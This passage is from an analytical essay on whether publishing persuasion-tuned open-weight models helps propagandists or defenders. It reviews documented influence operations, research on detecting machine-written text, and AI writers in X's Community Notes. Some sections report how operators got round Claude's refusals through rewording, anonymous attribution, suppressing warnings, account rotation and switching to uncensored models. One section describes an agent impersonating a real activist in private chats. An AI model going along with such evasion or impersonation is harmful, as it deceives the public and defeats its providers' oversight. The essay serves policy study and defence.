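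CopyCop may also have become less persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an untuned Llama of the same size was clearly less persuasive in conversation than GPT-4o, though the gap may be smaller for written articles. Dougan seems to have accepted a weaker model in return for one that would not refuse requests and that no company could switch off.

CopyCop still reached people after the change. Investigators often describe reach with the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category one covers material that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover wider public exposure. According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reached categories three and four and had reached category five at least once. Another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably published more, but CopyCop's stories spread to other platforms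 more consistently because pro-Russian influencers posted them to their existing audiences.

Some of the articles may be meant for chatbots rather than human readers. Dougan has spoken openly about getting Russian narratives into the material that chatbots learn from and search. The number of pages probably matters more for that purpose than the wording, so a model tuned to change people's minds would offer little advantage.

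### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most evidence about these campaigns describes what operators did, without measuring whether AI helped them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Generative propaganda* by studying DCWeekly, a site Dougan ran that shared infrastructure with CopyCop. DCWeekly began using generative AI in 2023, before Llama 3 existed, so its experience is not evidence about that model.

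The researchers compared the site's articles from before and after the change. With AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

The study covers only one site, and other things may have changed at the same time. For example, Dougan could have had more money or helpers that autumn. This problem affects the survey experiment less because the researchers controlled who read what, though the two sets of articles could still have differed in subject as well as authorship.

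If the result is right, AI let DCWeekly publish more propaganda, with each article about as persuasive as before. Persuasion tuning would instead aim to make each article more persuasive. The study shows that one propagandist gained from AI without such tuning, but it doesn't rule out that tuning would be useful to propagandists.

### A bot network that left ChatGPT

A second campaign made the same kind of move as CopyCop. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real people's posts about American elections. The accounts posed as conservatives, opposed some Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections, and campaigned on particular issues. Linvill and Warren, of Clemson University, also co-authored the DCWeekly study.

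The network had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounts Comprising at Least 686, Organized Activities*, relaying an NBC News report. That is about 190 posts per account, too low a rate to make any one account look automated. The accounts also replied to posts about sport to seem more natural.

The operators began with ChatGPT. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that in June 2024 they switched to an openly available model with fewer restrictions. That model belongs to the same family as one of the two that Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably used. If both identifications are right, two unrelated propaganda campaigns avoided refusals by using ready-made models from the same family.

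These two cases are the best evidence that publishing a tuned checkpoint can help propagandists in practice. Removing guardrails is relatively easy, so the operators could perhaps have done it themselves, but they didn't need to because somebody had already done it and put the result online. A persuasion-tuned checkpoint would be just as easy to download.

It is less clear whether the new model helped the bot network. Few people responded to the network's posts. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year, and that bots were still a small share of the accounts posting about politics. The available figures don't compare responses before and after June, so they cannot show whether the switch made a difference.

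### Operations on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published reports on influence operations since 2024. None of the operations in its first report rose above category two on the Breakout Scale, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Results were often similar two years later. In June 2026 the company exposed China-linked operators using ChatGPT to stir up opposition to data centres and tariffs in the United States. It rated the campaigns category one and category two, and CyberScoop found little evidence that they had attracted attention outside their own networks of accounts.

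In October 2026 OpenAI described two operations that had spread much further, which its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI rated one of them four and the other five, the first time it had reported what it considers a high-impact campaign, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

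*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation. The operators set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired local people who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them, and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

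Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications that cover international affairs. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments got few likes, views or replies.

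The Iranian operation helps show how much reach depends on where text is published, because the same people used the same model throughout. Text published by an established outlet could reach a large audience, while text posted by fake accounts reached hardly anyone. OpenAI saw the same pattern across the campaigns covered in these reports, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

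NPR also reports that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. A small model tuned to win arguments would be little help with that.

### Operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude, the company's closed model. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Some of the work they gave Claude | Category |
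|---|---|---|
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, articles | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh, supporting the Awami League party | Invented news for online videos | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, testimony for the United Nations, profiles of politicians | 3 |
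| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, articles, profiles of Iranians | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Not rated |

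Most of this material drew little or no response from real people. The widest genuine audiences came through state media, including radio and television. The operation in the Central African Republic reached category four because a local radio station, which already had listeners, broadcast its content every day. Journalists who investigate the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, say Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

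The ratings are rough. The Bangladeshi operation received a three, although Anthropic found no evidence that its videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The French and Malaysian operations received a two on a similar finding. The scale also measures only how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it.

The French agency and CopyCop both ran networks of fake local newspapers filled with rewritten news, and both needed articles in a fixed format. The agency used a much stronger model to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but its articles didn't spread beyond its own websites and accounts. CopyCop routinely reached the general public with a small and unreliable Llama model. The comparison isn't a fair test, because Anthropic stopped the French operation before it could build an audience, but it shows that a better model doesn't make up for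 a lack of influencers and state backing.

Several operators used Claude for work that a persuasion-tuned checkpoint would do badly or not at all. In the Central African Republic, Claude wrote contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president, as well as criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operators scored the articles, and Claude then recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The Turkish company used it to build software that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Iranian officials had it draw up plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. An organisation that needs help with programming, office management and translation will want a strong general model, even if it later uses another model for the final wording.

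One of the nine resembled the persuasion experiments more closely than the rest. The operators linked to the Iranian opposition had an AI agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then told it that it was now that person. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to a machine. The best evidence for persuasion tuning comes from conversations, so an operation like this could plausibly gain from a tuned model. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the conversations changed any minds.

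### Getting round the guardrails

Claude's guardrails blocked some requests but did not stop any of these operations. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which would have drawn the security forces' attention to them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to parts of the Malaysian project, that project's operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. In another case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to leave out the warnings.

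This record seems surprising given the July 2026 benchmark by Quelle and colleagues, in which the Claude models refused or softened most requests for propaganda. The difference is probably that the benchmark made a single request for a post supporting a harmful claim, while real operators spread their work over many sessions, and much of it was editing, translating and formatting, which honest journalists also ask for. So a low compliance rate in a benchmark doesn't mean that a determined operator will need an open model.

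Closing accounts also had a limited effect. OpenAI and Anthropic block access from Iran, and OpenAI also blocks Russia, but operators in both countries got in through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. At the price Musser assumed for replacing a closed account, all 29 would have cost about $200.

In the Kenyan case, a blocked user turned to another closed model instead of downloading one. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT in spite of its rules. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes China-linked operators who also used a closed model, although Chinese companies offer capable open-weight ones. Closed services are convenient, and as long as they remain usable, many propagandists will have little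 reason to run a model themselves.

### Small models in the laboratory

Laboratory evidence suggests that small downloaded models are capable enough for propaganda, despite CopyCop's difficulties. In *AI Propaganda Factories with Language Models* (2025), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found that small models on ordinary computers could keep up a political persona, meaning an invented character with fixed views and a way of speaking. The persona's description affected what the models wrote more than the choice of model did. When a model answered someone who disagreed, it held to its character's ideology more firmly and wrote extreme material more often.

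Olejnik scored the messages automatically, without human raters, so the experiments show that small models can produce consistent propaganda but not whether it persuades people. Consistency still helps an operator with hundreds of fake accounts, each of which has to sound like the same person from week to week. If the persona matters more than the model, though, an operator could get much of what they need by writing a good persona description, without waiting for a better checkpoint. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns and the infrastructure behind them.

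Open-weight models have also improved since CopyCop's errors in early 2025. In the benchmark by Quelle and colleagues, an unmodified Gemma 4 wrote most of the propaganda requested. An operator who wanted a local model now would have better choices than a modified eight-billion-parameter Llama.

### Misuse that nobody can see

The exposed campaigns can't show whether propagandists prefer closed models. Most of these campaigns used ChatGPT or Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic can read what people ask their models to do, and they employ investigators to look for misuse. Nobody can monitor open models this way when propagandists run them on their own servers.

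Suppose, for example, that 100 campaigns use closed models and 100 use downloaded ones. If providers expose 30 of the closed-model campaigns, and outside investigators identify the model in three of the others, the public record will contain ten times as many closed-model campaigns as open-model ones, even though the two kinds are equally common.

Investigators need luck to identify a downloaded model. CopyCop left remarks generated by its model in published articles, and its operator talked about the technology on camera. A group that proofread its articles and avoided interviews would leave much less evidence, so investigators might find its fake websites but would struggle to determine what had written the articles.

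The same problem also distorts comparisons of reach. A provider may catch an operation while the operators are still planning it, as Anthropic says it often does, so many closed-model campaigns are recorded before they have had time to find an audience. Outside investigators usually notice a campaign because it is already spreading, so an unsuccessful operation on a downloaded model might never be noticed. CopyCop's high ratings may therefore reflect which open-model campaigns get noticed more than what open models can do.

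Even with closed models, each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic cannot track an operation's material once it leaves Claude, and has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may also use different AI models at different stages of their work. Politology, a Russian group that grew out of Wagner's propaganda arm, seems to have used both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic linked its Central African case to the group, and OpenAI found signs that the same group was behind Dark Clark. If Politology also used a downloaded model for its most sensitive work, neither company would know.

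The companies also choose what to publish, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. Their reports are good evidence that particular operations took place, but they don't reliably show how common such operations are or how the unreported ones work.

### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Many researchers doubt that better text would help propagandists much, whoever supplies the model. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a post introducing a longer essay on AI and social media, argues that the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation rather than generating it, and that AI has not changed this. On this view, AI lowers propagandists' costs but gives them no new abilities.

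The exposed campaigns largely fit this account. The rewritten news on CopyCop's sites mattered less than the influencers who spread its invented stories. Thousands of articles from the French agency reached almost nobody, while a Russian operator with access to a radio station reached a national audience. If getting attention is the hard part, a checkpoint that makes each message a little more convincing would mainly help the few propagandists who already have an audience.

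The argument has weaknesses, however. Better writing can itself increase distribution. The Iranian operators reached large audiences because editors accepted their articles, and ChatGPT had improved both the articles and the pitches. AI can also help with distribution directly, as it did when the Turkish company used Claude to build and manage its fake accounts. And an agent that talks to an activist's friends in private doesn't need a mass audience, because it already has the attention of the people its operator wants to reach.

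When a campaign struggles to reach people, the value of more persuasive text can be hard to see. A more persuasive script might help a state broadcaster a good deal, because it already reaches many people and the effect on each listener would be multiplied across all of them. So a persuasion-tuned model would probably add most to campaigns that already have an audience, and least to the small operators who might find a free download most attractive.

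A large audience also doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The threat reports record views, shares, placements and official denials. Unlike the persuasion experiments, none of them measures beliefs before and after exposure.

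### Has anyone used a checkpoint tuned to persuade?

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) already listed as an unknown whether propagandists would do better to engineer models for influence than to use general ones. It suggested that they might adapt smaller models to tasks such as persuasion.

These reports contain no evidence that propagandists have used models tuned to persuade. The operations on ChatGPT and Claude used general-purpose models. CopyCop and the Clemson network seem to have used checkpoints tuned to comply with requests, not to persuade. Training a model not to refuse may not make it more persuasive, and FAR.AI's altered version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the standard one.

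Dougan's request to TASS comes closest. But training on state media articles would mainly make a model reproduce TASS's style and worldview. Llama became barely more persuasive even when trained to imitate conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues had selected for their success in changing opinions. Nobody had selected the TASS articles for persuasiveness, so there is little reason to expect training on them to work better.

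Propagandists may want a model that increases engagement more than one that changes beliefs. Recorded Future cites leaked documents in which Russian operators use engagement figures to show the Kremlin that their work is effective. The Malaysian platform had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the country's prime minister. People who report views to their superiors have more obvious uses for a model tuned on likes, such as the one Singh and colleagues trained on company tweets, than for one tuned to shift private opinion, because a change in readers' beliefs wouldn't show up in their reports as likes would.

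Commercial operators might be the first to decide that experiments or tuning are worth the money. The French agency and the Turkish company both sold influence to clients, and a firm like that could spread the cost across many contracts and advertise the result. A published checkpoint would save the firm this investment, but would be equally available to its competitors.

No one has found a persuasion-tuned checkpoint in a real campaign, but that is only weak evidence that no campaign has used one. Investigators narrowed CopyCop's model down to two candidates only because its operators made mistakes, and even then the investigators were partly guessing. Distinguishing a persuasion-tuned Llama from an ordinary one would be harder still, because both would write fluent articles. The tuned model's articles would shift readers' opinions by a few points more, but nobody would have surveyed those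 readers.

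## Does open release help defenders keep pace?

The argument that defenders need strong text generators as much as attackers do goes back to Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and found that it also detected those articles better than any rival program. They concluded that keeping such models private would leave the public with little defence.

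The argument that open release helps defenders still partly holds in 2026, because having a generator's weights makes its text easier to detect. But defenders can now recognise most text from ordinary models without the weights, and the AI-written corrections with the best evidence behind them come from commercial models.

### How Grover wrote the news

Researchers trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. They divided each article into its website, date, authors, headline and body, and trained the model to predict some of these parts from the others. A user could supply any of the parts and have Grover fill in the rest. Given the name of a newspaper and a headline linking vaccines to autism, it wrote an article in that paper's style, invented an author and reworded the headline to fit.

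Zellers and colleagues had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites and asked paid workers to rate both versions. The average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 out of 3 for the originals to 2.42 for the rewrites. But Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real journalists' articles, so it may have done well on propaganda mainly because the originals were badly written. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question of style. The study did not measure whether they believed the claims.

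### The generator as detector

To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers took a slightly earlier checkpoint from the same training run, added a final layer that classifies articles as human-written or machine-written, and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They did the same with other language models of the time. The table shows each detector's accuracy on single articles when the machine-written ones came from the largest Grover. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

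| Detector | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover, smallest | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2, smallest | 124 million | 67.7% |
| FastText, a simple word-based program | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's summary gives 92 per cent for Grover and 73 per cent for the best rival, the latter slightly higher than in the detailed results. But the largest Grover had about four times as many weights as any rival in the test, and Grover led models of the same size by at most nine points. Much of the gap therefore came from size, an advantage any large model could have had.

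The rest probably came from the way Grover sampled its words. At each step it sampled only from the most probable words, which together made up, say, 96 per cent of the total probability. People sometimes use words outside that group. If a person's word choices followed Grover's probabilities exactly, the chance of writing 100 words in a row without using an excluded word would be 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7 per cent. A long article with no excluded words is therefore suspicious, and Grover was the best tool for identifying which words it would have excluded.

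Defenders could also get a good part of the benefit without the largest model. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and several thousand from the medium one was about 78 per cent accurate. Without the medium model's articles, it did little better than guessing.

### The reasons for releasing it

Rowan Zellers defended the release in *Why We Released Grover* (2019), an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zellers argued that Grover was not good enough to do much damage, since propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. Keeping it private would also not stop a serious adversary, in Zellers's view, because the largest version had cost only about $35,000 to make ($25,000 for computing and $10,000 for data collection, according to the paper). Zellers added that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences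 properly, and that a website where they could only send requests to the model would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of their work.

The first reason no longer holds, since a 2026 model needs far less supervision. The second has held up better, though not quite as Zellers expected. Zellers thought a serious adversary would train a bigger model and have no use for Grover's weights. But the people behind CopyCop seem to have downloaded small models that others had altered, and Musser's cost estimates suggest that even governments gain little by training their own.

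Grover is also a weaker precedent for open release than it first appears. The team put the code and smaller models online for everyone, but shared the largest model, the strongest detector in the table, with more than 30 research teams after vetting their applications. This partly followed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Zellers was unhappy with the arrangement because vetting took a lot of time and the team had made up its own rules, when another group could easily have chosen different ones.

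### Later attempts to fool Grover

Publishing a detector lets outsiders look for its weaknesses. In a student project, *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) altered eight news articles and ran them through the medium-sized Grover detector. Swapping words for synonyms made no difference, but when the students gradually replaced the sentences of a real article with machine-written ones, Grover did not consistently detect the change until, on average, 23 per cent of the sentences had been replaced. It also classified machine-written texts of fewer than five sentences as human, which is a serious weakness because so much propaganda consists of short posts.

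The students then used Grover's weights to search for small edits that would reverse its classification, and found some that changed only a word or two. It was easier to make real news look fake than to make fake news look real. They tested only eight articles, too few to give reliable rates, but the method shows a drawback of publishing a detector. Anyone with the weights can test a text in private as often as they like, whereas a company that runs a detector as a service can at least see who keeps submitting slight variations of the same article.

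Defenders who download a checkpoint still need someone to maintain it. The students on this project also found the published code full of inconsistencies and had to rewrite parts of it before they could run their tests.

### Do detectors still need the weights?

Many detectors use a language model to calculate how probable each word of a text is. If the detector has the weights of the model that wrote the text, it can calculate that model's probabilities exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate them with another model.

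Detection still works better with the weights of the model that wrote the text. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) found that all the methods it compared were very accurate with the true source model, and that detection was harder with a stand-in. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that most methods had near-perfect scores when they used the generator's weights, though it tested mainly older models, such as GPT-2 and the early Llamas. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) used newer open models and found that access to the weights changes which method works best. Methods that compare the scores of two models do well when one of the two wrote the text, because that model assigns the words a much higher probability than the other does.

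Companies that sell detectors train them on large collections of human and machine writing, so they need samples of each model's output but not its weights. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two such products, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly labelled every test text from three recent leading models and all 200 human texts. General-purpose models have become good detectors too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, while Pangram flagged none. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with the model Sol and $376 with Pangram. A fact-checking group can therefore buy good detection of ordinary machine text without downloading any model's weights.

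Detectors can temporarily fail to recognise text from a new model. Soon after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the detector Pangram classified 66 per cent of the model's research abstracts as entirely human-written, according to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). An updated version did much better in May, about two months later. Pangram's makers achieved this without the weights of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has not published.

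### Fine-tuned models are harder to catch

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that the most accurate detectors respond largely to the style that models pick up in post-training. Further training can replace that style.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) of the National Research Council of Canada tested whether fine-tuning makes machine-written posts harder to detect. They fine-tuned four models from OpenAI and Meta on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets, which took between ten minutes and three hours and cost from 3 cents to $26 per model. The models then wrote posts on eleven divisive topics, such as abortion and the war in Ukraine. The detector GPTZero had an accuracy of about 94.5 per cent when the machine-written posts came from the standard GPT-4o,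 but only 49.4 per cent when they came from the version trained on 2,000 tweets. People did little better, at 54 per cent.

The experiment also gives the best available evidence on how much a published checkpoint would help someone build a detector. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. Guessing would again score 50 per cent.

| What the detector had learned from | Accuracy |
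|---|---|
| Nothing related to this model (GPTZero) | 49.9% |
| Posts by the same Llama before fine-tuning | 50.5% |
| Posts by a version fine-tuned on 800 of the same kind of tweets | 71.2% |
| Posts by the fine-tuned model itself | 80.1% |

Publishing the fine-tuned checkpoint would let anyone generate posts with it and train a detector that is right four times in five. That is much better than guessing, but a moderator who relied on it would still make many mistakes. The benefit also shrinks if a propagandist retrains the checkpoint slightly, as the nine-point drop for a close relative shows. Methods that use the weights directly were even more sensitive to such changes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of them scored 0.80 with the model's own weights, 0.69 with those of the untuned Llama and 0.67 with those of the close relative.

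So the weights of a tuned model mainly help defenders recognise that model's own text, and there would have been little of that text to find if the developer had kept the model private. A better argument for access is that a detector trained on one tuned model also works, in part, on related models, which could include those that propagandists have tuned in secret. But defenders can tune a model themselves for a few dollars, and a developer can share a model's output without sharing the model. Dawkins and colleagues, for example, offered other researchers their collection of 505,159 machine-written posts.

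They had tuned their models to sound like ordinary users, not to persuade. Persuasion tuning might give a model's writing a recognisable style, especially if a reward model consistently gives high scores to the same kind of reply, or it might hide the usual signs of machine-written text. A developer could test this before release by running a few thousand of the model's messages through the leading detectors, and then publish the results.

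### Machine-written does not mean false

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be less useful in 2026 than in 2019. Zellers and colleagues could reasonably treat a machine-written news article as suspicious, because few honest publishers used language models at the time. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) shows that many newspapers now use them.

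Suppose honest newsrooms used AI to write 200 of the 1,000 articles in a collection and propagandists used it to write ten. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 210 articles, and 95 per cent of them would come from the honest newsrooms. It would also miss every lie written by a person, including the kind of invented story that spread furthest from CopyCop's sites in 2024. Real detectors also disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as machine-written.

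Detecting machine text is still useful against fake crowds. If hundreds of accounts claim to be worried local parents and one program wrote all their posts, readers are misled about who is speaking, even if nothing else in the posts is false. Dawkins and colleagues had this case in mind, but they regard detection as only one piece of evidence, to be considered along with an account's history and its links to other accounts. They also warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more than others, and that many people have good reasons to use AI, such as writing in a second language.

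A different kind of program looks for signs that an article is unreliable, whoever wrote it. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision*, asked language models 18 questions about each article, such as whether it cited experts or made sensational claims, and combined the answers into a verdict. The method beat the best existing classifiers on two sets of news articles. Two of the three models were open, but these were general chatbots, and the method doesn't need a persuasive model. Its weakness is that a skilled propagandist can cite experts and keep a calm tone, and a good persuasive model probably would too.

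### What fact-checkers choose

Fact-checking organisations use AI for more than detection. For *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 24 people at 20 such organisations on six continents. The organisations used language models to monitor social media, group similar claims, search their own archives and answer questions from the public. One organisation's chatbot had more than 70,000 users.

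Most of them preferred open models in principle. They did not want to send unpublished investigations to an American company. After OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive in 2023, some wondered what would happen to their own services if the company collapsed. Guardrails on commercial models also made it harder to analyse hateful material.

Most of them used OpenAI's models anyway. GPT-4 was better than the open models of the time, particularly in languages other than English, and much easier to set up. Small teams had little time for fine-tuning. They also valued the same commercial guardrails for public chatbots, because users kept trying to provoke the chatbots into showing political bias.

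Open models have improved a lot since these interviews, so the complaints about quality are out of date, but fact-checking organisations probably still lack time and staff. An organisation that can't spare anyone to fine-tune a model may welcome a checkpoint somebody else has tuned, which is a fair point in favour of publishing. However, the fact-checkers wanted privacy, reliability, control over tone, and a chatbot that admits when it has no answer. They didn't ask for more persuasive models. An ordinary open model, or one tuned for accuracy, would meet most of those needs.

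### AI-written corrections on X

The largest trial of AI corrections is taking place on X, in its Community Notes program. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X began letting AI programs propose notes in 2025, but people still decide which ones appear.

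In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months. One commercial model, Grok-4-fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning and centrist volunteers rated the AI notes about ten points higher, while right-leaning volunteers rated them only about one point higher. But volunteers who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI had written it (an average of 37 per cent, against 26 per cent for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

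Despite their better ratings, X showed only 13 per cent of these AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their program had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so people often wrote their notes first and collected more ratings.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, seems to contradict this. It covered all 31,464 notes by AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that X showed 18 per cent of them, twice the rate for human notes. But R Street compared them with human notes on every kind of post, while Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged, where other people are more likely to want a note, so part of the difference must come from which posts they work on.

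X's own program wrote 52 per cent of the Community Notes shown in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the company that runs X. The program uses two models, the commercial Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok with extra training on what volunteers had found helpful. The second is probably the closest thing in wide use to a persuasion-tuned model for correcting falsehoods, since its training rewards notes that win over people with opposing views. The company has published the program's code and prompts, so others can examine or copy the design. Readers of the notes benefit from the tuned model without having its weights.

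These results concern ratings and don't show that the notes changed anyone's beliefs, whereas the debunking experiments showed that conversations did. Notes do seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have usually arrived after about 80 per cent of a post's likes, replies and other engagement. It also cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never get a visible one.

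A wrong note can also do harm without being approved. In October 2025, a proposed note falsely dated a television clip of a Boston protest to 2017. Most users could not see the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports.

### Checking the checkers

Someone independent has to check corrections when a few programs write half of them. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes* (2026) found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and raised the concern that their choice of languages and topics reflected how a handful of people had set them up.

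R Street and Indicator could investigate this because X publishes its notes, and R Street also had more than 35 million ratings. Neither needed any model's weights. R Street found, for example, that two of the 24 active AI writers did worse than the average person. Records of a system's output are usually more informative about its effect on the public than a checkpoint is. A company that published its weights but kept those records secret would be harder to hold to account.

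Other questions do require the weights. An auditor has to remove a debunking model's guardrails to find out whether it would then argue for falsehoods. An auditor also needs the weights to repeat a test after the developer has withdrawn the model from its service.

### Public or vetted access?

The table shows what each of these defensive uses needs from a persuasion-tuned model and whether that use would still be possible if the developer shared the weights only with researchers it had vetted.

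| Defensive use | What it needs | Would vetted access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting text from ordinary models | Samples of their writing | Yes; the tuned weights are not needed |
| Detecting text from the tuned model | Its weights, or many samples of its writing | Yes, if the makers of detectors get access |
| Handling private messages at a fact-checking group | A capable model on the group's own machines | Usually, since ordinary open models are already public |
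| Writing notes for a platform | A good model and access to the posts | Yes; commercial models already do this |
| Measuring the effect of corrections | Public records of notes and ratings | Yes; the weights are not needed |
| Studying what the tuning changed | The weights | Only partly, if the developer chooses who may look |

Vetting looks weakest in the last row. A developer might turn down the critics most likely to find a problem, or be slow to answer them, whereas anyone can study public weights without permission. Vetting also favours organisations that have time for paperwork. One fact-checker told Wolfe and Mitra that groups like theirs had to prove themselves to social media companies before they could use the companies' monitoring tools, a heavy burden for a small local organisation. A vetted copy can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA 1 did, and then attackers have the model while most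 defenders are still applying for access.

Openness can also bring in people a committee would not have thought to invite. According to Indicator, hobbyists run some of the AI note writers on X. They might well have failed a test of academic credentials, but their programs helped produce half of the visible notes. However, they needed open access to the platform, which X provides by letting anyone apply. X makes each new program submit 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. This tests what the program can do, which may be fairer than judging who the applicant is.

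For most of these uses, public weights give defenders convenience and independence from the developer more than new abilities, and that independence matters most when the developer has something to hide.

### Who adopts new tools faster?

Open release helps defenders keep pace only if they take up new models about as quickly as attackers do. Some fact-checkers had generative AI chatbots in 2023, the year John Mark Dougan's propaganda site DCWeekly began using AI to write articles. But attackers seem to have moved first with open models. A network of political bots had switched to an open model by June 2024, and CopyCop was very likely running its own by early 2025, while most of the fact-checkers interviewed in 2024 still only hoped to use them.

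Defenders moved quickly once a platform allowed AI programs to write corrections. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025, and by the following May such programs were writing half of the visible notes. By September 2026, the daily number of visible notes from people and AI programs together had risen by 86 per cent. Defenders achieved this through an arrangement with one platform, using commercial models and existing volunteers.

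Defenders face delays that attackers can avoid. Miller and colleagues found that of the 65 accounts that began X's trial for AI writers, 32 went on to publish a note for rating and 19 were still active. A propagandist can post a first draft immediately and loses little if it is wrong, but a fact-checker who makes the same mistake may lose the public's trust.

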